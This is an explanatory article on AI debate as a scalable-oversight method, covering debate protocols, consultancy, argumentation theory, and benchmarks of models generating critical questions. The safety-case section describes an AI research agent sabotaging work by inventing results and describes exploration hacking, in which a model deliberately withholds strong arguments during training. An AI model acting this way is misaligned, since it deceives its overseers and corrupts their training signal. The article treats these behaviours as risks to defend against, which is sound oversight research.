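# Debate as a method for overseeing AI: can replies to arguments be made reliable enough to help a judge?

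## What is AI debate, and what must a reply do for the judge?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two systems, the debaters, argue about an answer before a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do. The judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which side is right. The verdict can be used to check a single answer or to train the debaters by rewarding them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to give accurate feedback to systems more capable than their supervisors. "Debate" also names a technique in which several models discuss a problem and then vote, without a judge, to produce better answers rather than to supervise AI.

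### Answers that people cannot check

Developers train most language models partly on human ratings. People compare outputs, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Other tasks are ones a person can't do but can easily judge, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. In a third group, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may also need help to tell whether the alleged flaw is real. Debate continues in this way, with objections to answers and objections to those objections, until it reaches a point the person can decide.

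In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) gives the example of researchers asking a model to propose drug molecules for a new disease. The model may be able to combine more of the literature than any human could. But if nobody knows why it gave its answer, the answer is of little use, and a deceptive system could easily mislead its users.

### The 2018 proposal

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

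1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one side's win is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

The judge's instruction could simply be to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing". The debaters can be two copies of one model that improve by playing each other. This method, called self-play, is also behind the strongest Go programs.

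Debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, a debater who defends a false answer tends to lose to an opponent who exposes it, and training should push both sides toward honesty. Irving and colleagues describe this using Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They hope that in every such equilibrium, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the premise as an empirical question that must be answered separately for each setting.

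"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. It shouldn't end just because the judge feels certain, since after the first two statements the judge may be quite sure of Bali and have forgotten about the passport.

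The debaters in this exchange follow a single line through the tree of possible arguments instead of listing all the beaches and temperatures. The outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree, much as a novice can learn which of two strong Go players is better from the result of one game. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks could settle a very large class of problems this way (the complexity class PSPACE), but Irving and colleagues offer that result only as an analogy.

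Because the debate follows a single line, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every point they leave unanswered. A debater who abandons its argument loses. If the first debater had answered Bali with "no, Hawaii", Bali would still have been a sufficient objection to Alaska. Following a single line works less well when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, each of which an opponent could refute. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

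The 2018 experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of games. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on making the liar name its false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This is narrow evidence for the premise, because neither debater could lie about the pixels themselves.

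### How debate protocols differ

Later experiments vary the game in several ways, and each variation changes what a reply can do.

Debaters may speak in sequence or simultaneously. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before answering it and also gets the last word. Irving and colleagues proposed simultaneous turns as one way to correct that imbalance, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used them in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. With simultaneous turns, however, a reply can answer only what the other side said in the previous round, so the opening speeches can't respond to each other and any new claim in the final round goes unanswered. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried both orders and found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy.

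Sides may be assigned or chosen. In the 2018 proposal nobody has to lie, and both debaters may defend the same answer. Many later experiments instead assigned each debater one of two answers. After Bowman's talk, a listener asked why researchers did not copy peer review, where authors argue for what they believe. Bowman answered that nobody can assume a model's chosen side is the one its evidence best supports. He compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. Some designs give the debaters more choice than assigned sides do. In the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues, one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other has to oppose it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes its own solution, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. Their speeches are simultaneous,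 but the critic has already seen the solution, so even its first speech can reply to it.

The debaters also don't have to compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the contest with a step-by-step search for consensus. For one pair of models, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did about 3% worse than debate with stronger judges.

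Another choice is whether the judge can see the source material. Many studies use QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters read the whole story, while the judge sees only the passages they quote. Hiding the text lets present-day models stand in for superhuman debaters by giving them better information than the judge, rather than better reasoning. This works only if the judge can trust the quotations, so Kenton and colleagues provided a tool that checks whether a quoted passage occurs in the text. With code, logic or mathematics, the judge usually sees everything, and the debaters' advantage has to come from skill. A reply can therefore help just by quoting a new passage when the text is hidden, but it has to point out something the judge missed when everything is visible.

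Debate can take place in training or at test time. Irving and colleagues meant it for training, after which the model would give its answer without a debate. In the version Bowman describes, the reward depends on the judge's confidence, so if the judge is 75% sure of one answer, its defender gets a small positive reward and the opponent gets a small negative one. Kenton and colleagues, like Elasky and colleagues, ran debates between existing models and measured how well the judge did. The judge's performance is a stand-in for the quality of the training signal, but it cannot show what debaters would learn under the reward, which may include ways to exploit the judge's errors.

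### Consultancy and direct answering

To find out whether debate helps, researchers compare it with other methods. The simplest is direct answering, in which the judge decides alone. The other common one is consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions without an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces consultancy to work by Michael and colleagues in 2023.

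In the usual version, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a worst-case model of training on human ratings, where raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They also concede that it probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. A judge who always believed the assigned consultant would be right 50% of the time. In their experiments, the same model, when allowed to choose its answer, was correct on 88% of the questions with a source article, 84% of the text questions without one and 71% of those with images, so a judge who always believed it would get the same scores. Part of debate's lead over assigned consultancy therefore comes from how often the experimenters made the consultant argue for a wrong answer.

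Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the consultant choose which answer to argue for. Suppose the best case for the correct answer has convincingness *c*<sub>c</sub> and the best case for the incorrect answer has convincingness *c*<sub>i</sub>. A consultant trained only to convince will pick the answer with the more convincing case, so it gives the correct answer exactly when *c*<sub>c</sub> > *c*<sub>i</sub>. Assigned consultancy beats a coin toss only under the same condition. Roger concluded that open consultancy is usually more effective than assigned consultancy and sometimes more effective than debate, so researchers should check that their debate protocols improve on it. He gave a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat both methods on QuALITY. One commenter on the post objected that consultancy doesn't guarantee that *c*<sub>c</sub> > *c*<sub>i</sub>.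 A skilled arguer can produce a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert who sees only one of these proofs may accept it, but in a debate they see both and have to choose.

The results of Kenton and colleagues give some support to each side. On questions with a source article, open consultancy produced more accurate verdicts than open debate. But the consultant convinced judges about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so the accuracy came from the consultant's choices. Judges in open debate caught far more of the wrong choices but made some extra errors on the right ones. The wrong choices matter most for supervision, because a judge who endorses them teaches the model to repeat them.

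### A worked example

Suppose the task is to write a program that takes a list of whole numbers, positive or negative, and returns the largest. The proposer's program keeps a record of the largest number so far, which starts at 0 and changes whenever the program meets a bigger number. It gives the right result on most lists people would think to try. The critic replies that on the list −3, −1 the program returns 0, while the correct result is −1. The proposer answers that the record starts at the first number in the list, so the program returns −1. The debaters now disagree about a single fact, which the judge can check by running the program on that list. It returns 0, so the judge rejects it.

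The critic had already found a list to test, so the judge only had to run the program once and know that −1 is larger than −3. The judge did not have to write a correct program or search through endless possible lists. The critique made the judge's task this easy because it was relevant, strong, sound and checkable. Other things the debaters might have said show what goes wrong when one of these qualities is missing.

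Relevance means that the reply addresses the other side's point. The proposer could have answered that its program handles every list of positive numbers. That is true, and the judge could test it on a few lists, but the critic's list contains no positive numbers. The switch to Hawaii also fails to address the other side's point.

A strong reply would, if true, require the judge to change the verdict. The reply "Lists without a positive number are rare" addresses the critic's point, but the program would still be wrong, because the task asks for the largest number in any list. Critics make weak replies too, and these can be hard to recognise. Elasky and colleagues describe a task from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python programming problems, that asks for a series of dates including both endpoints. There are ten days from 1 to 10 January, but the benchmark's test required nine. Both debaters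 wrote programs that returned ten, so both failed the test. A critic could truthfully report such a failure, and anyone could confirm it by running the test, but it would not show that the program is wrong. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, most often because the task description allowed more than one reading.

A reply is sound if what it says is true. The proposer's claim about the starting value was relevant and would have saved the program, but it was false. Critics can be unsound too. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find real flaws but also included invented ones. A judge who believes an invented flaw withholds credit from a good answer.

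Lastly, a reply must be checkable, meaning that the judge can test it. Suppose the proposer had said that whoever wrote the task was thinking only of positive numbers. This would be relevant, might decide the matter, and could be true, but a judge with only the task description couldn't find out. Unlike soundness, checkability depends on the judge. A judge that cannot test a true critique has no more reason to believe it than an equally fluent false one.

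More turns of debate can sometimes make an uncheckable dispute checkable. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The critic names the lemma that contains the first mistake, the proposer defends it by citing a theorem and a definition, and the two continue until they disagree about a single inference. A reader who does not know what a "left adjoint" is can still see that if left adjoints are unique, and this object is one, then this object is unique. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and they leave open whether people can reliably check statements full of words they do not understand. The judge must also carry out the check. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges who treat the critic's speech as a claim to verify from judges who treat it as testimony to summarise, and only the first kind uses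 a checkable reply.

### What "reliable enough" would mean

How often replies must meet these requirements depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work this out for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The agent works in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results. The developers train the agent by debate, and they keep running debates and retraining it while it is in use.

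The argument has four links:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, during use.
4. At that error rate the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

On this view, reliability is measured by an error rate, and the fourth link determines how low that rate must be. Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that every remaining error does as much damage as it can, then ask how many bad actions effective sabotage would take. For example, an agent that performs 10,000 actions with an error rate of one in a thousand will commit about ten bad ones. The argument then holds only if sabotage needs clearly more than ten bad actions and separate runs cannot coordinate. Because the argument fails wherever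 a few errors could cause great harm, the sketch covers only what they call low-stakes uses.

Debate assumes that the debaters do not hold back during training. A model might avoid using a good counterargument throughout training so that training never reinforces it, which is called exploration hacking. The judge would then see weak replies and have no sign that stronger ones existed. Buhl and colleagues ask for "exploration guarantees" against this and admit that nobody yet knows how to obtain them. One of their ideas is to freeze the proposer and train its opponent further. If the proposer's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it had not been holding back.

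The second link also requires that a dishonest debater cannot win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find. The protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind for this also requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities debaters assign to individual claims must not overturn the result. Where stability fails, the protocol gives no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

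The judges need not be perfect, because random mistakes should average out over many debates. Systematic mistakes do not average out, because a recurring bias leads judges to reward the same false arguments each time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, a risk that a varied jury might reduce. In the safety case, a model that imitates human judges picks the winner, so both the humans' biases and any bias in the imitation can affect the result. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure.

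They do not think current techniques support a strong argument of this kind. The experiments so far address smaller pieces of it. Elasky and colleagues, for example, present theirs as a test of one prerequisite, that debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of correctness than the answer alone or a one-sided defence of it.

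## What kinds of reply can be made to an argument?

Suppose a town has just repaired an old footbridge, and a proposer argues that people can safely use it:

- Hall is a structural engineer.
- Hall says the footbridge is safe.
- So the footbridge is safe.

Philosophers classify replies to an argument by the part each reply attacks, argumentation theorists by the pattern of reasoning it questions, and debate coaches by its effect on the other side's case.

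### The parts of an argument

The first two lines are premises and the last is the conclusion. The inference, which is the step from the premises to the conclusion, relies on an unstated generalisation that structural engineers are usually right about whether bridges are safe. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this kind of generalisation a warrant and distinguished it from the exceptional circumstances in which it does not hold.

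Because there can be exceptions, both premises can be true and the conclusion still false. Such an inference is called defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the idea to Aristotle. In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that courts depend on defeasible reasoning. For example, special circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists, even when the agreement meets the standard definition of one. A court has to reason this way because it never has all the facts, only the ones the two parties present, and the judge in an AI debate is in much the same position.

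In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, so a critic has fewer options. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* gives this example: John was in Holland Park this morning, and Holland Park is in London, so John was in London. Nobody can consistently accept both premises and reject the conclusion. If a witness says he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, that has to count against the premise that John was in Holland Park. Debaters often present arguments about code and mathematics as deductive. A critic who finds a gap in a supposed proof is denying that one of its steps is deductive.

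### Attacking a premise, the inference or the conclusion

The critic can attack a premise of the footbridge argument by showing that Hall isn't an engineer. It can attack the conclusion by reporting that another engineer, Park, calls the bridge unsafe. Or it can attack the inference by pointing out that Hall's own firm carried out the repair. This last reply gives a reason not to rely on Hall's word in this case, but no reason to think that the bridge is unsafe. It also doesn't dispute that Hall is an engineer or that she called the bridge safe. Argumentation theorists call an attack on a premise undermining, an attack on the conclusion rebutting and an attack on the inference undercutting.

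The philosopher John Pollock worked out the difference between rebutting and undercutting, and in *Defeasible Reasoning* he illustrates it with someone who has seen only white swans and infers that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some are not, which rebuts her conclusion. Then Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent, which undercuts Herbert's reply. She still believes that Herbert made the statement, and she has no new evidence about swans, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident. But his statement no longer gives her a reason to change her mind, so her original conclusion is reasonable again. A reply to a reply can therefore make an argument reasonable again without adding any support for it.

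Attacks on a conclusion work in both directions, so if Park's opinion counts against Hall's, Hall's also counts against Park's. Pollock describes a person in a windowless room who hears from one reliable visitor that it is raining and from another that it is not. Without other evidence, the person should form no belief about the weather. A judge who has to pick a winner can't suspend judgment in this way, and has to guess when two debaters merely contradict each other. An attack on the inference can break the tie because it removes one side's support without weakening the other's. Showing that Hall is biased is enough to win if the critic only has to show that the proposer has not proved its answer, but a critic who is defending the answer "unsafe" still needs evidence for it.

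ASPIC+, a framework for building formal logics of argument, makes these distinctions exact. Let A be the attacking argument and B its target.

- A undermines B if A's conclusion contradicts an uncertain premise of B.
- A undercuts B if B uses a defeasible rule *r* and A concludes that *r* does not apply in this case.
- A rebuts B if a defeasible step in B leads to some claim φ and A concludes not-φ.

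An argument may have several steps, and a reply can attack any defeasible one. The category of a reply depends partly on how much the proposer has spelled out. Evidence that Hall is not an engineer attacks a premise if the proposer simply stated that she is one, but it attacks an intermediate conclusion if the proposer inferred this from her business card. Some logicians would write the warrant into the argument as a premise, so that every attack becomes an attack on a premise. Modgil and Prakken keep the categories separate partly because people jump to provisional conclusions and then argue about exceptions. In a debate, the category matters less than whether the judge can see which step the reply disputes.

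An attack can also fail because it is too weak. In ASPIC+, an undercutting attack always succeeds, but an attack on a premise or a conclusion fails if the attacking argument is weaker than the point it attacks. Checking this requires a way to rank arguments by strength, and Modgil and Prakken show that two reasonable methods can give different results. For example, a professor is snoring in a university library. Snoring is misbehaviour, and the library may exclude people who misbehave, but it may not exclude professors. Suppose the rule about excluding people who misbehave is the strongest, the rule protecting professors is weaker, and the claim that snoring is misbehaviour is the weakest. Suppose also that it is less certain that the person is snoring than that they are a professor. The library may exclude the professor if only the last rule in each argument counts, but not if an argument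 is only as strong as its weakest part.

Some theorists prefer the last-rule method for legal reasoning. But Modgil and Prakken give an argument of exactly the same form about whether a fitness enthusiast born in Scotland likes whisky. The weakest-part method seems better for that argument, because doubt about each step should carry through to the conclusion. ASPIC+ lets users choose both the method and the ranking.

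### Argument schemes and critical questions

Knowing that an inference is open to attack doesn't tell a critic how to attack it. Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, approached the problem by collecting common patterns of reasoning, called argument schemes, and giving each one a list of critical questions about the ways it tends to fail. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, puts the number of schemes at about sixty. The scheme for argument from expert opinion runs as follows:

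- E is an expert in subject D.
- E says that claim A is true.
- A belongs to subject D.
- So it is plausible that A is true.

It comes with six critical questions. In the footbridge case, they could produce these replies:

| Question | The critic's reply | Target | What the proposer could show in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert? | Hall qualified last month and has never assessed a bridge. | Premise | Hall's record of past assessments |
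| Field: is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? | Hall designs office blocks, and the danger here is that the river will wash away the foundations. | Premise | That her training covers river foundations |
| Opinion: what did E actually say? | Hall said that the deck was safe and did not mention the supports. | Premise | Her full statement |
| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable? | Hall's firm did the repair and would have to pay for further work. | Inference | That the firm had no stake, or that an outsider checked the work |
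| Consistency: do other experts agree? | Park, also an engineer, says that the bridge is unsafe. | Conclusion | Why Hall's opinion deserves more weight than Park's |
| Evidence: what does E's opinion rest on? | Hall has read the builder's report but has not inspected the bridge. | Inference | Measurements that support her opinion |

The targets in the table follow Modgil and Prakken, who analyse a similar scheme for people in a position to know something. They treat the scheme as a defeasible rule and each critical question as a pointer to a possible counterargument.

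Writers on schemes disagree about who has the burden of proof after a question. On one account, asking any of the six questions suspends the argument until the proposer answers. A critic can then ask all six in a few seconds and leave the proposer answering them for the rest of the debate. In ASPIC+, a question alone does not attack an argument, so "Is Hall honest?" has no effect until the critic supplies an argument for doubting her honesty.

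Walton and the computer scientist Thomas Gordon took a position in between. Some questions challenge something the proposer has assumed, such as that Hall has evidence for her opinion, and the proposer must answer these once the critic asks. Others suggest an exception, such as dishonesty, and the critic must offer some evidence for it before the proposer has to answer. This division suits a debate with limited turns, because neither side can use up the other's turns with questions that take no effort to ask.

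These questions are useful to a judge who knows less than the expert. A judge who couldn't calculate the load on a footbridge can still find out whether Hall inspected it and who paid her. Walton's *Appeal to Expert Opinion* compares the difficulty of challenging scientific experts today with the difficulty of questioning religious authority in the past. American courts face the same problem with expert witnesses. Godden and Walton (2006), in *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, argue that the courts' changing rules for admitting expert testimony are best understood as a set of critical questions.

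### Working out which arguments survive

Once both sides have replied several times, the judge has to decide whether to accept the original claim. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to do this that ignores the content of the arguments. His abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. An argument is acceptable relative to a set S if each of its attackers is attacked by some member of S. The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments that are acceptable relative to it. It is the most cautious of several answers the theory offers about what to believe.

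A judge can compute it by hand. Suppose the footbridge debate has produced five arguments:

- H: Hall is an engineer and says that the bridge is safe, so it is safe.
- F: Hall's firm carried out the repair, so her word cannot settle the matter.
- C: The contract names a different firm, so Hall's firm did not carry out the repair.
- P: Park is an engineer and says that the bridge is unsafe, so it is unsafe.
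- T: Park inspected the bridge before the repair, so Park's opinion is no guide to its present state.

F attacks H, and C attacks F. H and P attack each other, and T attacks P. The computation goes like this:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers. These are C and T.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks. C eliminates F, and T eliminates P.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers have all gone. F and P were the only attackers of H, so H survives.
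4. Repeat until nothing changes. The grounded extension is {C, T, H}, and the judge should conclude that the bridge is safe.

Without T, the judge can still accept C and reject F, but H and P still attack each other and have no other attackers left. The grounded extension is then just {C}, and the judge should form no view about the bridge. Pollock's rain example has the same result. A bolder method, which looks for the largest sets of arguments that can be accepted together, would find both {C, H} and {C, P}.

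*TRACE* summarises the rule as "innocent until attacked, reinstated when its attacker falls". Its result depends entirely on the list of attacks. Suppose the critic adds an argument W, that Hall misspelled the name of the river in her report. If the judge lists W as an attack on H and the proposer doesn't respond, the grounded extension becomes {C, T, W}, and a spelling mistake has overturned the verdict. If C relied on an invented contract, the computation would still eliminate F, which would do as much damage in the other direction.

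The rule also favours whoever speaks last. Nobody can attack an argument made in the final turn, so a judge who counted every reply as an attack would accept it automatically.

Modgil and Prakken similarly object that Dung's theory gives no guidance on how to build arguments or identify attacks. ASPIC+ fills part of this gap by allowing an attack only where one argument's conclusion contradicts a specific part of another. The spelling mistake would then count as an attack only if the critic could connect it to Hall's competence or honesty. This helps with relevance, but ASPIC+ still takes its premises from information the user supplies, and Pollock's theory also takes its premises as given. A judge who can't tell whether the contract is real therefore can't rely on the result, even if it is calculated correctly.

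### Replies in competitive debate

Dung's arguments either stand or fall. Human debaters often aim for less than that, because they usually argue about policies, where each side can be right about something. Suppose the proposer now argues that the town should reopen the footbridge because this would keep walkers off a busy road bridge nearby. Debate coaches would teach a critic five kinds of reply:

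- The critic can deny the point: walkers would go on using the road bridge, because the footbridge leads to a locked park.
- It can mitigate the point: only a dozen people a day would switch.
- It can turn the point against the proposer: the footbridge comes out on a stretch of road with no pavement, so walkers would be in more danger from traffic than before.
- It can outweigh the point: even if the road bridge is risky, a collapse would kill more people.
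- It can concede the point: the road bridge is dangerous, and the only question is whether the footbridge is safer.

Denial fits easily into the three targets of attack, but mitigation doesn't, because it weakens the proposer's argument without defeating it, and Dung's framework can't represent that. Outweighing doesn't defeat the argument either, but requires the judge to compare it with another. An unanswered turn hurts the proposer more than an unanswered denial, because the proposer loses a benefit and also acquires a harm.

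Turns can also go wrong when combined, as coaches warn. The critic could argue that reopening the footbridge would put more walkers on the road, or that more walkers on the road would be good because they slow the traffic. Either argument alone would be a turn, but together they support reopening the footbridge.

A concession helps the judge by narrowing the dispute. In the holiday debate, for instance, the first debater didn't dispute that Bali is warm and objected only about the passport. In a debate that follows a single line of argument, a debater can safely concede any point that its own answer doesn't depend on.

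### Fallacy lists

Lists of fallacies classify mistakes in reasoning, such as attacking the speaker (ad hominem), misrepresenting the other side's position (straw man) or treating a correlation as a cause (false cause). Each name suggests a reply. For example, a debater who calls an argument a false cause is attacking the inference from correlation to causation.

Naming a fallacy rarely shows that an argument is bad, because many fallacies have the same form as good arguments. The footbridge argument is an appeal to authority, but saying so gives the judge no reason to doubt Hall. The reply about her firm could be called ad hominem because it concerns her rather than the bridge, but it is a good reason not to rely on her word. Walton's critical questions were partly an answer to this problem. They let a judge distinguish reasonable appeals to experts from unreasonable ones, which a list of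 fallacies would give the same label.

Fallacy names can help a judge spot bad replies. A straw man, for example, is by definition irrelevant to what the other side said, and the judge can check for one by comparing the reply with the original argument. Judges need such help, since fallacious arguments have swayed AI models acting as judges in experiments.

### What debaters and judges can do with these lists

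A debater can use the classifications as a checklist. After finding a reply to the conclusion, it can look for replies to each premise and to the inference, then work through the critical questions for the scheme. This makes it less likely to overlook a whole type of objection. The debater must still find the facts for itself, such as who repaired the bridge when it uses the trustworthiness question to look for a conflict of interest. Some debating systems also store a library of general rebuttals, but these still have to fit the particular case.

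A judge can use the same questions as a checklist. *TRACE* combines three of the theories described above to assess an AI agent's argument. The evaluator extracts Toulmin's parts from the argument, checks it against Walton's questions, and applies Dung's rule to reach a result. It picks the list of questions that fits the argument, so it doesn't have to invent objections. It then records which questions the agent answered, which it evaded, and which defeat the argument outright. It also computes a coverage score, the fraction of applicable questions that were answered.

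The coverage score is easy to misread because it gives every question equal weight. If the proposer answers five of the six questions about Hall, its coverage is 83%, whether the missing answer concerns a detail of her career or the fact that she never saw the bridge. The separate record of fatal questions therefore matters more than the score.

### Tests of language models

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) is the largest test of whether models can ask critical questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 passages from real debates and online discussions, on subjects from politics to airline policy, and wrote about 22 questions for each with the help of Walton's templates and a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers who specialise in misinformation then labelled the nearly 5,000 questions. They labelled a question useful if its answer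 could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to challenge anything, and invalid if it was off the subject, too general, badly reasoned or not critical. They labelled 61% useful.

One speaker in the collection, for instance, says that money left industry in the developed world because that form of capitalism was not producing large enough surpluses. A useful question is whether anything else could explain why the money left. The question "Does this argument support Socialist policies?" is invalid.

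Calvo Figueras and Agerri then asked 11 models for three questions on each of 34 held-out passages. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced useful questions 56.65% of the time, averaged over three automatic scoring methods. GPT-4o scored 53.7% and the weakest model 41.8%. These figures probably somewhat underestimate the models, because questions that matched none of the human-labelled ones received no credit. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

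The models also repeated themselves. About half the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, either how the speaker would address some related matter or what evidence supported a claim. A general question can still be a good reply if it is about the right claim. Claude also relied heavily on the evidence template, but more of its questions were useful because it was better at choosing which claim to ask about.

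Models were much worse at recognising a useful question than at producing one. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave three models the annotators' guidelines and asked them to label the questions, no model's agreement with the human labels rose above 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simpler instructions, worked examples and extra training barely changed this. The human annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.54, so the task has no clear right answers. But this is still a bad sign for debates with a weak AI judge, which has to tell relevant objections from irrelevant ones without any reference answers.

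Specialised systems raised the scores in a competition based on the same data. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of 13 teams scored 67.6%, against 44.1% and 52.9% for two models with simple prompts. Each team submitted 102 questions, so the winner had 69 useful ones and the runner-up 64. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry, which used two copies of GPT-4o. One wrote eight candidate questions, and the other, instructed to be a very strict and sceptical judge, picked the best three. Every team that added a step to select among candidates reported an improvement. One team had two models debate whether a question was useful while a third decided which side had won, but its system scored only 55.9%.

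Three of the four best teams in the competition said that Walton's schemes helped. The winners used the schemes for only half of their candidate questions, because the schemes made the questions better but less varied. Two other teams tried schemes but left them out of their final systems, and one of these found that its questions had become rigid. Calvo Figueras and Agerri had earlier found that questions from Walton's templates and questions from models tend to address different aspects of an argument, which is a reason to use both.

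A critical question only points to a reply, but researchers have also trained models to write the reply itself. *Argument Undermining* (2021) describes a system in which one model finds the premises most open to attack and another writes a counterargument to them. The counterarguments improved when the second model's training included information about which premises were weak. *Is Safer Better?* (2024) applies a similar method to hate speech, with the weakest premise or conclusion as one of several possible targets. Both studies assessed the text of the replies, but neither tested whether reading them would make a judge's verdicts more accurate.

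### Do real disagreements have this structure?

In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains why he turns down grant applications for argument maps, which break a dispute into premises and conclusions so that people can mark the faulty ones. He thinks most attempts to improve arguments this way are doomed. People can argue endlessly about whether COVID lockdowns hurt the economy, but even if they did, it doesn't follow that lockdowns were a bad idea. That depends on how large the harm was, on every other harm and benefit, and on how to compare one person's loss with another's gain. Someone who objects to lockdowns on civil-rights grounds may reject the whole calculation.

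Alexander also says that arguments rarely depend on a false fact or a named fallacy, and that people who have to give up a false claim usually defend their position on other grounds. He once took part in a panel on why people disagree about AI risk, and the closest the panel came to an answer was that people weigh evidence differently. Some put great weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly. Others distrust theoretical arguments and expect slow change.

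Some of this criticism applies only to crude maps. Alexander complains that they make every argument look like a logically necessary syllogism, whereas ASPIC+ has defeasible inferences and a ranking of strength. But the user has to supply that ranking, and in the lockdown case the ranking is what people disagree about. Some argumentation theorists would put the answers to Walton's questions into a Bayesian network, which calculates how much each answer should change the judge's confidence, but somebody still has to supply the probabilities. Alexander is right that the classifications don't give a judge a way to weigh one consideration against another.

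His other objections have less force against AI debate. He doubts that enough people want to argue in a structured way, but AI debaters don't have to be recruited. A debate also doesn't have to map the whole dispute, because it follows a single line of argument. And in many of the tasks that researchers use, a debater with the wrong answer has to say something false or leave something out. The dispute about the program that finds the largest number depended on a single fact that the judge could check. There is no such fact in the dispute over lockdown policy. The more an answer depends on weighing considerations, the less help a judge can expect from a list of attacks.

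The passages that Calvo Figueras and Agerri used contain about three argument schemes each, which suggests that ordinary political talk has some of this structure. But they had first removed every passage in which earlier annotators found no scheme, on the grounds that it contained no argument, so the data can't show how much real disagreement the schemes miss. Specialists agreed moderately about which questions could challenge a passage, which is some evidence for Alexander's side. The competition measured only whether questions were useful, not whether they would lead a judge to better verdicts.

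## How can a system find a relevant reply while the debate is running?

In a live debate, a speaker listens to four minutes of argument and then has to pick out a point worth answering, find an answer and start talking. IBM's Project Debater did this against expert human debaters in 2018 and 2019, mostly by collecting replies before the opponent spoke. Language models can compose a reply to any speech they read, so designers of newer systems focus on supplying good material and deciding which points to answer.

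### Project Debater's public debates

IBM began work on the system in 2012 and held the first public debates in June 2018. According to IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*, Noa Ovadia, the 2016 Israeli national champion, argued against subsidies for space exploration, and Dan Zafrir, another Israeli expert, debated telemedicine. IBM chose both topics from a curated list to ensure a meaningful debate, but it had not trained the system on them.

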